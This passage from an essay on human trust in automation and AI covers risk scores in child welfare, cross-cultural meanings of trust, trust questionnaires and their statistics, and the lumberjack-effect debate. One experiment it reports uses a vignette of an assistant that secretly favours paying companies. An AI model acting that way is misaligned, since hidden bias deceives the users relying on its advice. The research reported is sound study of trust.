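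The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard's classic account of divination describes the poison oracle of the Azande in central Africa in the 1920s. A man with a serious question, such as whether someone had bewitched his wife, had an operator give poison to a chicken and address the question to the oracle. The chicken's death or survival gave the answer. The operator then reversed the question and gave poison to a second chicken to confirm the answer. If events later proved the oracle wrong, people blamed stale poison, a broken taboo or witchcraft, and kept consulting it.

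Cearns argues that both procedures turn uncertainty into an answer that people can act on for the time being. Both depend on specialists to interpret the result, and on trust in a process that the person affected can't inspect. Their authority comes partly from this opacity, a point she borrows from the anthropologist Alfred Gell. He argued that technical work impresses people most when they can't imagine how anyone did it, so that they forget the labour and the choices behind it. A post on the blog of CASTAC, a group of anthropologists who study science and computing, adds that whether an answer is attributed to gods or to mathematics, somebody chooses what goes in, frames the question and announces what the answer means. The post describes that person as a political actor with local interests.

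This is useful because it directs attention to the interpreter. Like the operator of an oracle, an official who tells a family "the system has flagged you" does not seem to be the author of the judgement. Anyone who wants to contest the decision then has to challenge a procedure rather than a person. Testing the model's accuracy would not reveal this problem.

The comparison has limits. Engineers design an algorithm to track its target, whereas much divination relies on chance. A council can also compare a risk score with what later happened to the child. CYP Now's *Machine learning in children's services* (2021) reports a test of this kind by What Works for Children's Social Care, a research centre that built models with four local authorities to predict whether cases would escalate. None of the 24 models reached the threshold for success. Zande operators published no comparable results.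 A council would resemble them more closely if it always blamed the data, and never the model, when the model missed a child. A fieldworker could find out whether that happens.

The claim about authority also needs qualifying. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed word-for-word transcripts of discussions among child welfare workers. The workers disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to extreme ones. This is hard to reconcile with simple enchantment, because if opacity made people defer to a score, the workers should have deferred to scores of every size. Their selectivity may be sensible, since a mid-range score often leaves them about as uncertain as they were before. The finding does agree with Cearns that interpretation matters, because the workers decided which scores counted.

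### Control and the rules around the machine

People still disagreed about whether the borough's software should inform social workers' decisions or replace them. Anthropologists expect such disputes to depend as much on the arrangements around a machine as on the machine itself. Cearns gives the example of an irrigation scheme that Sri Lanka's government built along the Mahaweli river from the 1960s. Water flowed downhill from farm to farm, and settlers at the top took too much, leaving those at the bottom short. Gravity made this possible, but older villages in the area had long had procedures for sharing water. The scheme had none, so new sluice gates alone would not have solved the problem.

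On this view, the value of being able to override a machine depends on the surrounding rules. The miners could take the controls at any moment, and Jason could not easily stop them. Henry owned his software's code but had no say over what other people connected it to. At the other extreme, some Uber drivers speak of being "blessed by the algorithm" when it sends them a good customer. Cearns cites this as evidence that people give AI a place once reserved for gods. The phrase may only be a joke, but people make such jokes about things they can neither understand nor challenge. People may also take the blame for a machine's failures when the rules give them little influence over it but hold them responsible for its results.

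### Trust that binds both sides

In Mayer and colleagues' definition, only the person who trusts is vulnerable. *Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI* (Amugongo, Bidwell and Mwatukange, 2025) reports on people who understand trust differently. The researchers surveyed 157 people who had grown up in 25 African countries and worked with AI, studied it or took a professional interest in it. Most had links with workshops on trust and AI in Namibia and Ghana. After some multiple-choice questions, the researchers asked them to describe briefly what trust meant to them.

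Many respondents mentioned reliability, consistency or transparency, as an engineer would, but they tended to combine these words with moral ones, such as honesty and respect. Several described a mutual obligation. A technology researcher wrote, "Trust is reciprocity, a two-way relation between a collection of things." A commerce student described trust as faith that someone will do "their best", even if the outcome is not what either side wanted.

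The philosopher Cornelius Ewuoso, on whom Amugongo and colleagues draw, develops a similar view from African communitarian ethics, in which people become fully human through their relations with others. On his account, trust sets a standard for how both parties should treat each other, so the one who accepts trust becomes vulnerable too. The person who trusts needs to believe that the other has their interests at heart and will try to do the job, but need not be certain that the other is able to do it.

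Ewuoso's account can conflict with calibration, the idea that trust should match reliability. Under calibration, someone who trusts a well-meaning helper with a poor record is making a mistake. On Ewuoso's account they may not be, as long as the helper tries, admits failure and makes amends. An alarm can do none of these things, so this kind of trust has to be placed in the people who run it. A hospital could improve its model and still lose patients' trust if nobody took responsibility for the remaining errors.

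Translation also makes trust surveys harder to compare between countries. Translators render "trust" in Yoruba as *gbekele*, which means dependability, and in Tswana as *tshepa*, an expectation that others will behave responsibly. A Yoruba survey question about trust in a hospital's AI would therefore be closer to a question about performance, while the same question in Tswana would be closer to one about conduct.

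In the same survey, 76 of the 111 respondents living in Africa (68%) trusted AI used by a local doctor or in a national hospital, compared with 16 of the 46 living elsewhere (35%). Amugongo and colleagues suggest that respondents in Africa may have pictured a doctor with whom they had a long-standing connection, and that those living elsewhere may have heard more about racial bias in medicine. Both explanations are plausible, but the survey doesn't provide enough evidence to decide between them. People who emigrated may also have differed from the others before they left.

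The study had no comparison group from other continents, asked its questions in English, and drew 90% of its answers from people with university degrees, so its results shouldn't be read as "the African concept of trust". The researchers acknowledge that people elsewhere also connect trust with morality, and Mayer and colleagues' concept of benevolence partly overlaps with this idea. Still, the answers show that educated people who know the technical vocabulary can mean something by "trust" that the standard definition leaves out. Amugongo and colleagues similarly criticize Pink's study for not saying what cultures its nine participants came from, although recruitment through its researchers' own contacts suggests wealthy Western societies.

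Other fieldwork gives reason to doubt that trust is the normal basis of social life. Weichselbraun and colleagues discuss Matthew Carey's research in the Moroccan High Atlas and Florian Mühlfried's in Georgia. People in both places trade, marry and cooperate without starting from trust. If so, people may also be able to work well with a machine they trust little. Weichselbraun and colleagues also warn that audits and inspections meant to create trust can deepen suspicion, because they remind people that someone thought checking was necessary.

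### From field notes to a claim

Ethnographers start with detailed notes to turn months of observation into a claim that could be shown to be wrong. Suppose an ethnographer spends six months in a council office that uses risk scores. One afternoon she sees a social worker return from a home visit, write most of a report and only then open the child's risk profile. She notes the order of events and the worker's words. That evening she types up a full account, keeping what she saw separate from her interpretation.

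After some weeks she goes through her notes and gives similar passages the same label, a step ethnographers call coding. She labels eleven passages "profile opened after decision". She then drafts the claim that social workers here use the score to support decisions they have already made.

Next she looks for cases that don't fit. She finds a worker who opened the profile first and brought a visit forward because of it. That worker had joined the team a month earlier, so the ethnographer narrows her claim to experienced staff. If the narrower claim is right, the newcomer's habits should change over the following months, and an experienced worker who gets an unfamiliar kind of case should open the profile sooner than usual. She can check both. She can also ask the staff whether they recognise her description, but their answer won't settle whether it is accurate, for the same reason that the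 airline pilots' predictions about an engine fire didn't settle what they would do.

It would count against her claim if the system's log showed that staff open most profiles before visits, when she isn't in the room, or if workers often changed a decision after seeing the score. There may also be a more mundane explanation, such as the software opening the profile only once someone has started a report. If she can reinterpret all of these as support, we can't learn anything about the office from her claim.

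Readers of published ethnography often see only the results of the analysis. Pink and colleagues sorted their transcripts by the topics of their interview questions, then wrote summaries and longer accounts of individuals, moving between the material and their theories. This method is orderly, but it tends to reproduce the categories the interviewers started with, and readers can't see which passages the researchers considered but left out. Suchman's transcripts are better evidence in this respect because a sceptic can read the columns and propose another account of what the users were doing.

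### Few sites, one observer and no effect sizes

Critics of ethnography say it studies too few cases to support general conclusions. Nine people are too few to estimate how common an opinion is. If three of the nine hold it, the share in the population they came from could be anywhere from about 7% to 70%, even if the researchers had chosen them at random. Cearns and Knox worked in one borough, while the University of Bristol's *The (problematic) rise of predictive analytics in children's social care* cites a study that identified 53 UK councils using predictive systems in child and family welfare.

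Ethnographers answer that they are trying to find out what happens, and why, before anyone counts how often. Small samples can be good for that. If 30% of people in an industry share some habit of thought, the chance that at least one of nine randomly chosen people will show it is 1 − 0.7⁹, or 96%. For a habit shared by 5%, the chance falls to 37%. So a few careful interviews will usually reveal common ways of thinking but often miss rare ones. People recruited through one another probably resemble one another, which makes the real chances lower. One case can also refute a universal claim. For example, seeing one pair of competent adults go wrong despite clear instructions is enough to refute a designer's belief that such instructions determine what users do.

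The objection that findings depend on the observer is harder to answer. A different observer in the same office would make different friends, hear different complaints and write different notes. Staff may also behave differently when someone is watching, though that is hard to keep up for six months. Ethnographers usually reply that experimenters make personal choices too, such as what to count as following a robot, and that good fieldworkers describe their own position so that readers can allow for it. Such descriptions make the bias visible but don't remove it. Recordings and a second observer help. Returning to the site later helps less than one might hope. When Derek Freeman disputed Margaret Mead's account of adolescence in Samoa, critics could reply that he had worked in a different place and decade.

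Ethnography produces no effect sizes, as its critics complain, and its defenders mostly don't want any. They argue that an average effect of "the risk score" assumes the score is the same thing in every office, when one office uses it to start an investigation and another puts it at the back of a report. The delivery robot that some hospital units welcomed and others resented supports their point. But a council deciding whether to renew a software contract has to know whether more children are safe with the software than without it, and months of observation can't establish that, even if the observer comes to understand the office well.

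Published studies also supply the answer less often than they should. Burke, Knowles and Ashworth (2026), in *Beware the algorithm*, searched 5,393 records for empirical research on predictive analytics in children's services and found 37 studies that met their criteria, with little reporting of error rates. A fieldworker is well placed to ask why a council would buy software without those figures, who at the council has asked for them and what answer they got. To obtain the figures themselves, someone has to follow both the children the model flagged and the children it didn't. Even then, the social workers would still have an objection, because they thought it wrong to treat a mother as bound to repeat her past. A council can't use an error rate to decide how much weight to give that objection.

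## Can trust be measured?

If a survey recorded the social workers' objection as low trust, a manager might respond by buying a more accurate model, which would not address the objection. Some researchers would say the measurement was sound and the manager misread it. Others doubt that trust can be quantified at all.

Trust is a construct, a quality that psychologists infer from people's answers, behaviour or bodily responses because they cannot observe it directly. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, reviewed the available methods and complained that researchers often claim to measure "trust" when they have measured only one part of it, such as a belief about the machine's ability.

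### Twelve statements and an average

The most widely used questionnaire dates from 2000. Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury grouped words that people connect with trust in machines and turned the groups into 12 statements. The first five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". The other seven include "The system is dependable", "The system has integrity" and "I can trust the system". People rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Researchers subtract each of the first five answers from 8, so that a higher number always means more trust, and then average all 12.

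Suppose a nurse rates the sepsis alarm 2, 1, 3, 4 and 2 on the distrust statements, and 5, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5 and 6 on the others. Reversing her first five answers gives 6, 7, 5, 4 and 6, so her total is 63 and her average, the trust score, is 5.25. A colleague who finds the alarm dependable but is also suspicious of it might answer 6 to everything, which gives 4.3. Somebody with no opinion who ticks 4 throughout gets 4.0, so the average hardly distinguishes that person from the colleague with mixed feelings.

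This would not matter if trust and distrust were opposites, as the scale's designers had reason to think. They reported correlations between the two of about −0.95, where −1 is a perfect inverse relation. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) tested the scale on AI, found a weaker relation, and recommends measuring the two separately. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, also found that the statements fell into two groups, but they point out that the distrust statements are the ones with reversed scores, so the split may only reflect how people respond to negative wording.

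McGrath and colleagues also tested whether trust scores change when they should. They gave 270 Americans short stories about an AI system, such as an assistant that recommends phone plans. In one version the assistant had found the reader a good plan, and in the other it had left them stuck for six months with poor reception. Average trust was 5.0 after the good recommendation and 3.4 after the bad one. In another experiment, an assistant that secretly favoured paying companies scored 2.8, and an honest one scored 5.1.

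The scores also predicted whether people intended to follow the phone assistant's advice. Adding them to a statistical model raised the share of variation in intentions it explained from 42% to 73%. This increase is less impressive than it looks, because "I can trust the system" and "I would follow the system's recommendation" are almost the same statement, and people rated both within minutes, about the same imaginary assistant. McGrath and colleagues say the next step is to measure behaviour.

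Twelve statements take too long to answer in the middle of a task, so many researchers ask a single question, such as how much a person trusts the system from 0 to 10. The disadvantage is random error. If statements correlate with one another at *r* on average, the reliability of the average of *k* of them, meaning the share of its variation that isn't random error, is roughly

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

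In McGrath and colleagues' data, *r* was about 0.55. A single statement would therefore have a reliability of 0.55, and all twelve together would have one of 0.94, which matches the figure they report.

As a compromise, they propose a short form with three statements, on which people rate how confident they are in the assistant, how reliable it is and how far they can trust it. Its reliability was 0.97, higher than that of the full scale. By the same formula, the three answers must correlate at about 0.92, so people are more or less answering one question three times. High reliability therefore doesn't show that a scale covers everything people mean by trust. For example, none of the three statements concerns honesty, although people gave the dishonest assistant lower scores on them.

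Of the original 12 statements, "I am familiar with the system" correlated least with the total, at only 0.33 to 0.39. This does not fit well with Pink's theory that trust rests largely on familiarity, but an imaginary phone service is a poor test of that theory.

A trust questionnaire may also measure a general good impression of the system. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, people who reported more trust in an automated adviser also strongly tended to rate it as more usable. They answered both questionnaires at the end of the same session, so both ratings may reflect the same general satisfaction.

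### Behaviour and the body

Researchers who doubt what people say can count what they do. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, people searched X-ray images of bags with help from an automatic aid. The researchers used the questionnaire and two behavioural measures:

- Compliance is the number of flagged bags that the person rejected, divided by the number that the aid flagged.
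- Reliance, in a narrower sense than usual, is the number of cleared bags that the person passed, divided by the number that the aid cleared.

If the aid flags 40 bags and a screener rejects 30 of them, her compliance is 75%. But a screener who never looked at the aid might have rejected 28 of those bags because she saw the knives herself, and her compliance would be 70% without any reliance on the aid. Agreement shows reliance only when researchers know what the person would have decided alone, for example because they asked for an answer before showing the advice. Counting how often people agree with *wrong* advice also helps, though people's own mistakes sometimes match the machine's.

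Researchers still use such figures as a substitute for trust. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) treats users' estimates of a system's accuracy as an indirect measure of trust. But an estimate of accuracy is only a belief about the system, and people can't always act on it. The nurses in Modesto could estimate how often their alerts were false, but they had to respond to every one.

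Physiological measures include sweating, heart rate, brain activity and eye movements. Kohn and colleagues note that these may avoid the problem that people are poor judges of their own minds. But the same signal can have several causes. Eye-tracking researchers usually assume that operators look at a machine less when they trust it, but operators also look at it less when they are busy. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) describes an experiment in which people watched an automated task less as their workload rose, while their trust in the automation fell, so a researcher with only the eye movements would have concluded that trust was rising.

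### How well the measures agree

Patton collected 25 correlations between people's trust ratings and how much they used or agreed with automation. They averaged 0.15, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. If both measures follow bell curves, a person who trusts the machine more than most has about a 55% chance of relying on it more than most, compared with 50% if trust and reliance were unrelated.

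The individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71. The highest came from only six people, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about −0.24 to 0.97. The average may be slightly too high, because one study gave a figure for a significant correlation but not for a non-significant one. Random error in the measures would make the average too low, but not by enough to matter much. If the questionnaire's reliability were 0.9 and the behavioural count's only 0.5, the true correlation would be about 0.22.

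Trust ratings and eye movements seem to agree better, with an average correlation of −0.31, and Patton suggests that monitoring may be the best behavioural measure of trust. The evidence for this is thin, because the average comes from only three correlations, two from the same study of 35 people and the third from a study of six. It also leaves out a study in which people with higher trust in the system clicked for more information more often.

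*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), the published version of the review, adds that when experimenters made automation more reliable, people's trust ratings rose twice as fast as their use of it. A designer who measured only trust would have overestimated the change in behaviour.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) appears to contradict all this. It reports correlations of 0.80 to 0.95 between how much people trusted an AI assistant and how often they accepted its advice. The difference lies largely in the arithmetic. The researchers pooled the interactions of all their users, sorted them by the trust level that the user had last reported, and correlated the averages of these groups. Averaging removes most of the differences between individuals. If the correlation for single interactions is *r* and each group contains *n* of them, the correlation between group averages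 is roughly

*r* / √(*r*² + (1 − *r*²)/*n*).

With *r* = 0.15 and *n* = 100, this gives 0.83. A relationship too weak to predict much about any one person can therefore look very strong when a researcher averages over many people.

Both results can be correct, and they suit different uses. If average trust is much lower on one hospital ward than on another, staff on that ward will probably follow the alarm less often, but the averages are little help in predicting which nurse will ignore it on a given night. The 2026 review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* finds that researchers increasingly separate trust from reliance in principle, but have paid little attention to how they measure appropriate reliance.

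### Is complacency an explanation?

One might ask whether the construct explains anything before arguing about correlations. In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) used the term "folk models" for everyday accounts of the mind that researchers have adopted as if they were science. Their main example was complacency, the supposed state in which operators stop checking a machine because it has worked well for so long.

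The grounding of the *Royal Majesty* can illustrate the three parts of their case. Suppose an investigator writes that the crew missed the navigation failure because they were complacent. First, the word "complacent" relabels the failure to check without breaking it down into things one could measure, such as how often the officers compared the ship's position with another source. Second, no evidence could count against the explanation, because the investigator could call the officers complacent whether they rarely checked the position or checked it often and missed the error. Third, investigators stretch the idea too far when they use it to explain accidents at sea and in the air, because researchers studied it in people watching gauges in a laboratory.

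The psychologist John Flach warned in 1995 about circular explanations that use "situation awareness", a person's grasp of what is going on around them. Complacency can be part of such an explanation, as when the officers are said to have lost awareness of where the ship was because they were complacent, and the evidence that they were complacent is that they lost awareness. This also matters outside universities, because investigators and courts now accuse pilots and other professionals of losing situation awareness, as though that were a cause rather than a description of what went wrong.

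Dekker and Hollnagel proposed that researchers pay less attention to uncertain states of mind and more to what people do.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008, defending the constructs of situation awareness, mental workload and trust. They cited a large body of experiments and argued that researchers can measure these constructs through behaviour, physiology and questionnaires, and can distinguish them from performance. They concluded that the constructs are falsifiable and help predict how people and machines perform together.

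### Does prediction break the circle?

Researchers can avoid this circularity by measuring trust separately before the event it is supposed to explain, because they can then make a prediction that might be wrong. For example, they could count how often each ship's officer checks the position on ordinary nights, and then see whether those who check least are the ones who miss the next failure.

But if it turned out to be right, Dekker and Hollnagel could fairly say the result supports their view. Checking is a behavior, and calling a low number of checks "complacency" adds only blame.

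Trust is a better candidate because a nurse can fill in a questionnaire before she has used the alarm, when there is no behaviour to count.

The low average correlation of 0.15 supports Parasuraman and colleagues' position that claims about trust can be tested, since a notion that no evidence could contradict would not have produced it. But it also weakens their case for using trust to predict what individuals do.

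Many of the studies also measured trust after the task, which makes them a weak test of whether trust predicts use. Sheridan suggested in 1989 that people come to trust the things they depend on, in which case use would cause trust. Some experiments find that more reliable automation raises trust, and that this accounts for part of the increase in use. But experimenters assign the reliability and not the trust, so something else that reliability changes may explain the increases in both trust and use.

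Trust may predict more when considered alongside self-confidence. In Patton's own experiments, people used automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their confidence in themselves. A nurse who trusts the alarm but trusts her own eye more has little reason to follow it. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes another complication. A harder task can make people depend more on an automatic aid because they are struggling, while the aid's more frequent errors reduce their trust in it.

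The best-supported criticism of trust questionnaires is that researchers overgeneralise from them. Researchers use the same 12 statements to measure trust in cars, medical apps and baggage scanners, but the relationship between trust and use varies from slightly negative to strongly positive. Until researchers can predict where that relationship will be strong, a trust score from one setting is a poor guide to behaviour in another.

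Researchers could help settle the matter when a hospital introduces a new alarm. They would measure the nurses' trust and self-confidence beforehand, publish their predictions, and then record which warnings each nurse followed over several months. They would need about 350 nurses to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.15, and only one study in Patton's table was that large. If measuring trust improved on predictions based on the nurses' past behaviour with similar alarms, Parasuraman and colleagues would have an answer to the charge that trust is a folk model. If repeated studies found no improvement, researchers would have good reason to stop using trust to explain what individuals do.

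### People as components

In 2024, twenty years after their first critique, Hollnagel and Dekker published a broader one. They argue that since Fitts, human factors has treated people as unreliable parts of a machine. The paper doesn't discuss trust scales, but its argument is relevant to them.

They describe a computer as a finite automaton. It has a fixed set of states and recognisable inputs, and rules determine its next state and output from its current state and input. Such a machine works only if the user supplies an input it recognises, so the designer has to assume that users will interpret each display in one of a few expected ways. This amounts to treating users as automata too. Suchman's copier failed for this reason when users did something its designers had not foreseen.

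Real work depends on people departing from set procedures. Hollnagel and Dekker cite a study of anaesthetic teams whose new monitoring equipment did not suit heart operations. Before each operation, the staff went through a long routine of assigning channels, resetting sensors and rearranging the display, and came to call the result the "normal" screen. An engineer who treated this variation as error and removed it would have made the equipment harder to use. Hollnagel and Dekker recommend asking staff why their way of working makes sense to them, and what is the stupidest thing they have to do to make the equipment work.

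The paper's history is somewhat one-sided. It quotes the opening pages of the 1951 report on how little anyone had done to improve the worker, but the report's foreword also argued that machines should be made for men. An engineer could also answer that a model may represent a person as a component without implying that people are nothing more, just as a map may show a town as a dot. Trust is an odd target for the complaint, because machine parts do not trust each other, and researchers became interested in trust because operators did not behave like parts.

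The criticism applies more clearly to what organisations do with the scores. If a hospital finds that its nurses have little trust in an alarm and sends them on a course to raise their trust, it is adjusting the people to fit the machine, even though the nurses may have been right about the alarm.

One could test the two approaches by giving some wards a fixed procedure for using the alarm and letting others adapt it. If the wards that could adapt it treated septic patients sooner without giving more patients needless treatment, that would support Hollnagel and Dekker. If those wards did worse, that would suggest variability is a liability, which Hollnagel and Dekker deny.

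### What people say about trust

Anthropologists object that even a questionnaire that predicted behaviour perfectly would record only what people say about their trust at one moment, not how they came to trust. Jason's miners might have scored low on all the positive statements, but researchers would not have learned from the score that the machine's results were on a computer the miners never looked at. Some engineers share part of this concern. *Systemic Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published in an ergonomics journal, argues that researchers often examine trust in AI too narrowly and should make more use of naturalistic methods.

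Survey researchers can reply that ethnographers also depend heavily on what people tell them, as Pink did in interviews, and usually hear from far fewer people. Because everyone answers the same questions, a questionnaire can show that trust fell on one ward but not on another, which helps an ethnographer decide where to look. Researchers can also repeat a questionnaire, and McGrath and colleagues developed their three statements partly so that others could follow trust as it grows, breaks down and recovers.

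This last answer meets only half of the objection. Repeated scores can show that trust fell on a given day, but someone still has to find out what happened that day. Repeating a question also doesn't help if it means different things to different people, as the Yoruba and Tswana versions do.

National surveys raise these problems on a larger scale. In 2025 Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, working with the accountancy firm KPMG, published a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. It found that 46% were willing to trust AI systems. With a random sample of that size, sampling error would be less than half a percentage point either way. The wording of the question and the point on the answer scale at which the researchers count someone as willing could easily change the result by more.

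The 46% figure is useful for comparisons. If the same researchers ask the same question again, recruit people in the same way and get 36%, something has probably changed. The figure doesn't show whether trust is too high or too low, because "AI systems" covers everything from spam filters to medical diagnosis, and no single level of trust would suit them all.

The share of people willing to trust AI also doesn't show how many rely on it. In the same survey, 66% said they used AI regularly, so at least 20% of respondents used it regularly without being willing to trust it. These people may check everything it produces, use it only where mistakes are harmless, or have an employer who requires it. The two percentages don't distinguish between these groups, although only those who check everything are doing what a safety engineer would want.

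To find out how much surveys miss, researchers could send a survey team and an ethnographer separately to the same dozen workplaces before a software update. Each would predict in writing where staff would keep using the system and where they would start working around it. If the survey scores predicted this as well as the ethnographer did, managers could skip months of fieldwork. If the ethnographer did better, and could name beforehand the local arrangement that made the difference, the surveys would have missed something that affected how staff used the system.

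## Do laboratory findings hold in real work?

Many experiments on automation use students who have practised a task for a few hours, rather than the staff who do the real work. Designers then apply the results to aircraft, power stations and hospitals. Ecological validity is how closely a study's conditions resemble the conditions in which people apply its results. Researchers disagree about how much ecological validity a finding needs, and one of their longest arguments is about what happens when automation fails.

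### The lumberjack effect

The disputed claim is that more automation helps people perform better while it works, but makes them perform worse when it fails. Its supporters call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, give the example of software that helps surgeons navigate during an operation. If the claim is right, surgeons using a more automated version should be faster and more accurately guided when the software works, and do worse when it makes an error.

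The main evidence is a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues published in 2014. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers worked with rankings. They ranked the designs in each experiment by degree of automation and again by results, treating any difference that was not statistically significant as a tie. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which in the absence of ties is

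τ = (pairs of designs in the same order in both rankings − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

It equals 1 if every increase in automation raised the measure and −1 if every increase lowered it.

| Measure | Experiments | Average τ |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload | 12 | −0.24 |

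The benefit is better established than the decline during failures. That decline was statistically significant (p = 0.03) only because the researchers tested only for a decline. Testing for a change in either direction would have given a p-value of about 0.06. The decline looked much larger, at −0.90, when they compared machines that recommend or choose an action with machines that only analyse information. But that figure seems to come from two experiments, both by members of the same group.

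Some designers nevertheless learn the trade-off as a rule. Undated slides on a NASA training site list it among general principles of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, object that only 4 of the 18 experiments tested anyone other than students. According to their table, only one of those four measured performance after a failure. It tested air traffic controllers and found no significant effect.

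### Eight crews and a stuck valve

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the claim on licensed nuclear operators in a simulator that reproduces a whole plant. Eight crews of three used a computer system that guided them through operating procedures. Each crew worked with four versions of it, from fully manual to highly automated.

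Every session began with a routine test of the plant's pressure-relief valves, and one valve stuck open. The automation could not continue to the next step, and the crew was supposed to close a second valve to block the leak. Later in the session, a fault such as a leak or a failed pump made the stuck valve a problem again, as did an automatic reactor shutdown. If the crew did not close the second valve quickly, the plant would lose coolant and its temperature would drop too fast.

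More automation improved the operators' situation awareness and made no detectable difference to workload or to how well the crews handled the failure. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying the lumberjack effect to complex work. Wickens and colleagues replied with five objections.

The valve broke, but the procedure system did not. Wickens and colleagues argue that a working aid should help a crew deal with a broken valve, so there is no reason to expect more automation to do harm. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that the broken valve stopped the automation and left the crew to take over. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2023), they use three aviation events to argue that researchers define automation failure too narrowly. They have a point, because in some accidents the software did what its programmers intended but acted on a false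 sensor reading.

However, the automation in their experiment stopped in view of the crew. A crew that has stopped checking would be in most trouble if the automation instead carried on with wrong information. Jamieson and Skraaning also seem to have been unsure how to classify the task. Their 2018 table lists the performance result under routine work, while the later article treats it as performance during a failure.

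Jamieson and Skraaning acknowledge that their experiment did not measure routine performance. They therefore cannot show that there was no trade-off, though they did measure the side of it that matters most for safety. A related experiment, described in their slides *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), measured both sides. Automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no detectable effect on performance after a failure, as a sceptic of the trade-off would predict. But judging by the reported statistics, only about six people took part. They were mostly engineers rather than licensed operators, worked alone, and did not have to use the automated procedures.

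With eight crews, a comparison of two versions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is at least about 1.2 times its standard deviation across crews. It would often miss smaller losses. In their reply, *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning added data from two more scenarios in the same series. They again found no effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70), and this time they estimated the statistical power at 94%.

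This is the strongest part of their defence. But statistical power depends on the size of the effect being tested for, so the new analysis makes a large loss unlikely without ruling out a small one. A designer would learn more from a confidence interval for the loss than from either p-value.

The result on situation awareness contradicts the lumberjack effect most directly, but it is also the least convincing. After each session, operators rated how important various plant measurements had been, and the researchers checked whether the ratings agreed with those of experts. During a failure, the crew needs to know whether a valve is open, and Wickens and colleagues point out that an operator may know that the valve's position matters without knowing what it is.

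Jamieson and Skraaning reply that no measure of awareness is well validated for this kind of work, and that the meta-analysis accepted indirect measures too. They also wanted to avoid stopping the simulation to question people. These are fair reasons for choosing the questionnaire, but they don't show that it measured what operators knew about the plant at the time.

In their own ratings, operators found it harder to work with the automation and to stay involved in the task as the automation increased. According to the 2018 slides, which appear to describe the same experiment, these effects were clear and larger than the overall effect on situation awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning discount the ratings because the lumberjack model concerns performance rather than opinions, and because people may simply dislike an unfamiliar system.

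Wickens and colleagues are right that the ratings deserve more weight. The ratings show at least that operators noticed the difference between the versions. They don't show that performance would suffer, because people can misjudge how well they perform. Skilled crews might have made up for the difficulty by working harder, but then their reported workload would probably have risen, and the researchers found no such effect.

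Another problem may matter more than these five. The lumberjack effect is mainly about failures that operators don't expect, but each crew met a stuck valve in all four sessions and may have come to expect it. People tend to detect later failures better than the first. Jamieson and Skraaning report that some crews never worked out the remedy, so the task did not become easy with practice, but those crews could still have been watching for the fault.

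The experiment is evidence against a large loss of performance when automation stops openly and the crew is half expecting trouble. It doesn't refute the lumberjack effect for silent or surprising failures. Wickens and colleagues note that accident reports often mention the same problems, but these reports can't settle the question either, because they leave out the flights on which pilots noticed the failure and took over. The lumberjack effect is a good reason for designers to test how staff cope with a failure, but it doesn't reliably predict that they will cope badly.

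In a later experiment, *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025), participants looked for aircraft on conflicting paths in simulated air traffic control. They had a simple aid that highlighted aircraft and a more advanced, more automated one, which failed only once for each participant so that the failure would be a surprise. They were worse at detecting this failure when the highlighting failed too, apparently because they relied on the highlighting to direct their attention. A simple aid may therefore be a useful backup for an advanced one, but only if the two don't fail together. The experiment doesn't show whether experienced controllers would do the same at work.

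### Why working life may differ

Professionals could handle machine failures better or worse than laboratory participants do. In most experiments the machine fails at random, so participants can learn how often it fails but not when to expect it. At work, failures usually have causes, so an operator who has seen a sensor malfunction in cold weather can watch it more closely in winter. But a laboratory participant who sees several failures in an hour is better prepared for the next one than an operator whose system last failed three years ago.

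Macnamara (2026) points out that the systems in early research on automation bias also differed from AI, because they followed fixed rules and always gave the same output for the same input. AI systems adapt to new inputs, and many imitate expert judgement. Macnamara suggests that people may therefore be especially likely to favour information from an AI over information from a person, even when the AI is less accurate. If so, the older experiments would underestimate the bias. But AI also makes different kinds of mistakes, and people may find some of them easier to spot.

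Even the idea of a "degree of automation" can be hard to apply outside the laboratory. Jamieson and Skraaning's slides describe a 1998 experiment in which specialists had sorted realistic plant scenarios into high and low automation. When the two researchers tried to confirm the sorting from records of what the automatic devices and operators had done, they could justify almost any classification, depending on how they did the calculation. Several airlines also started with a fixed scale of automation levels for their pilots and later gave it up, because pilots combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions in ways that don't fit a single scale.

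### Work that nobody had planned

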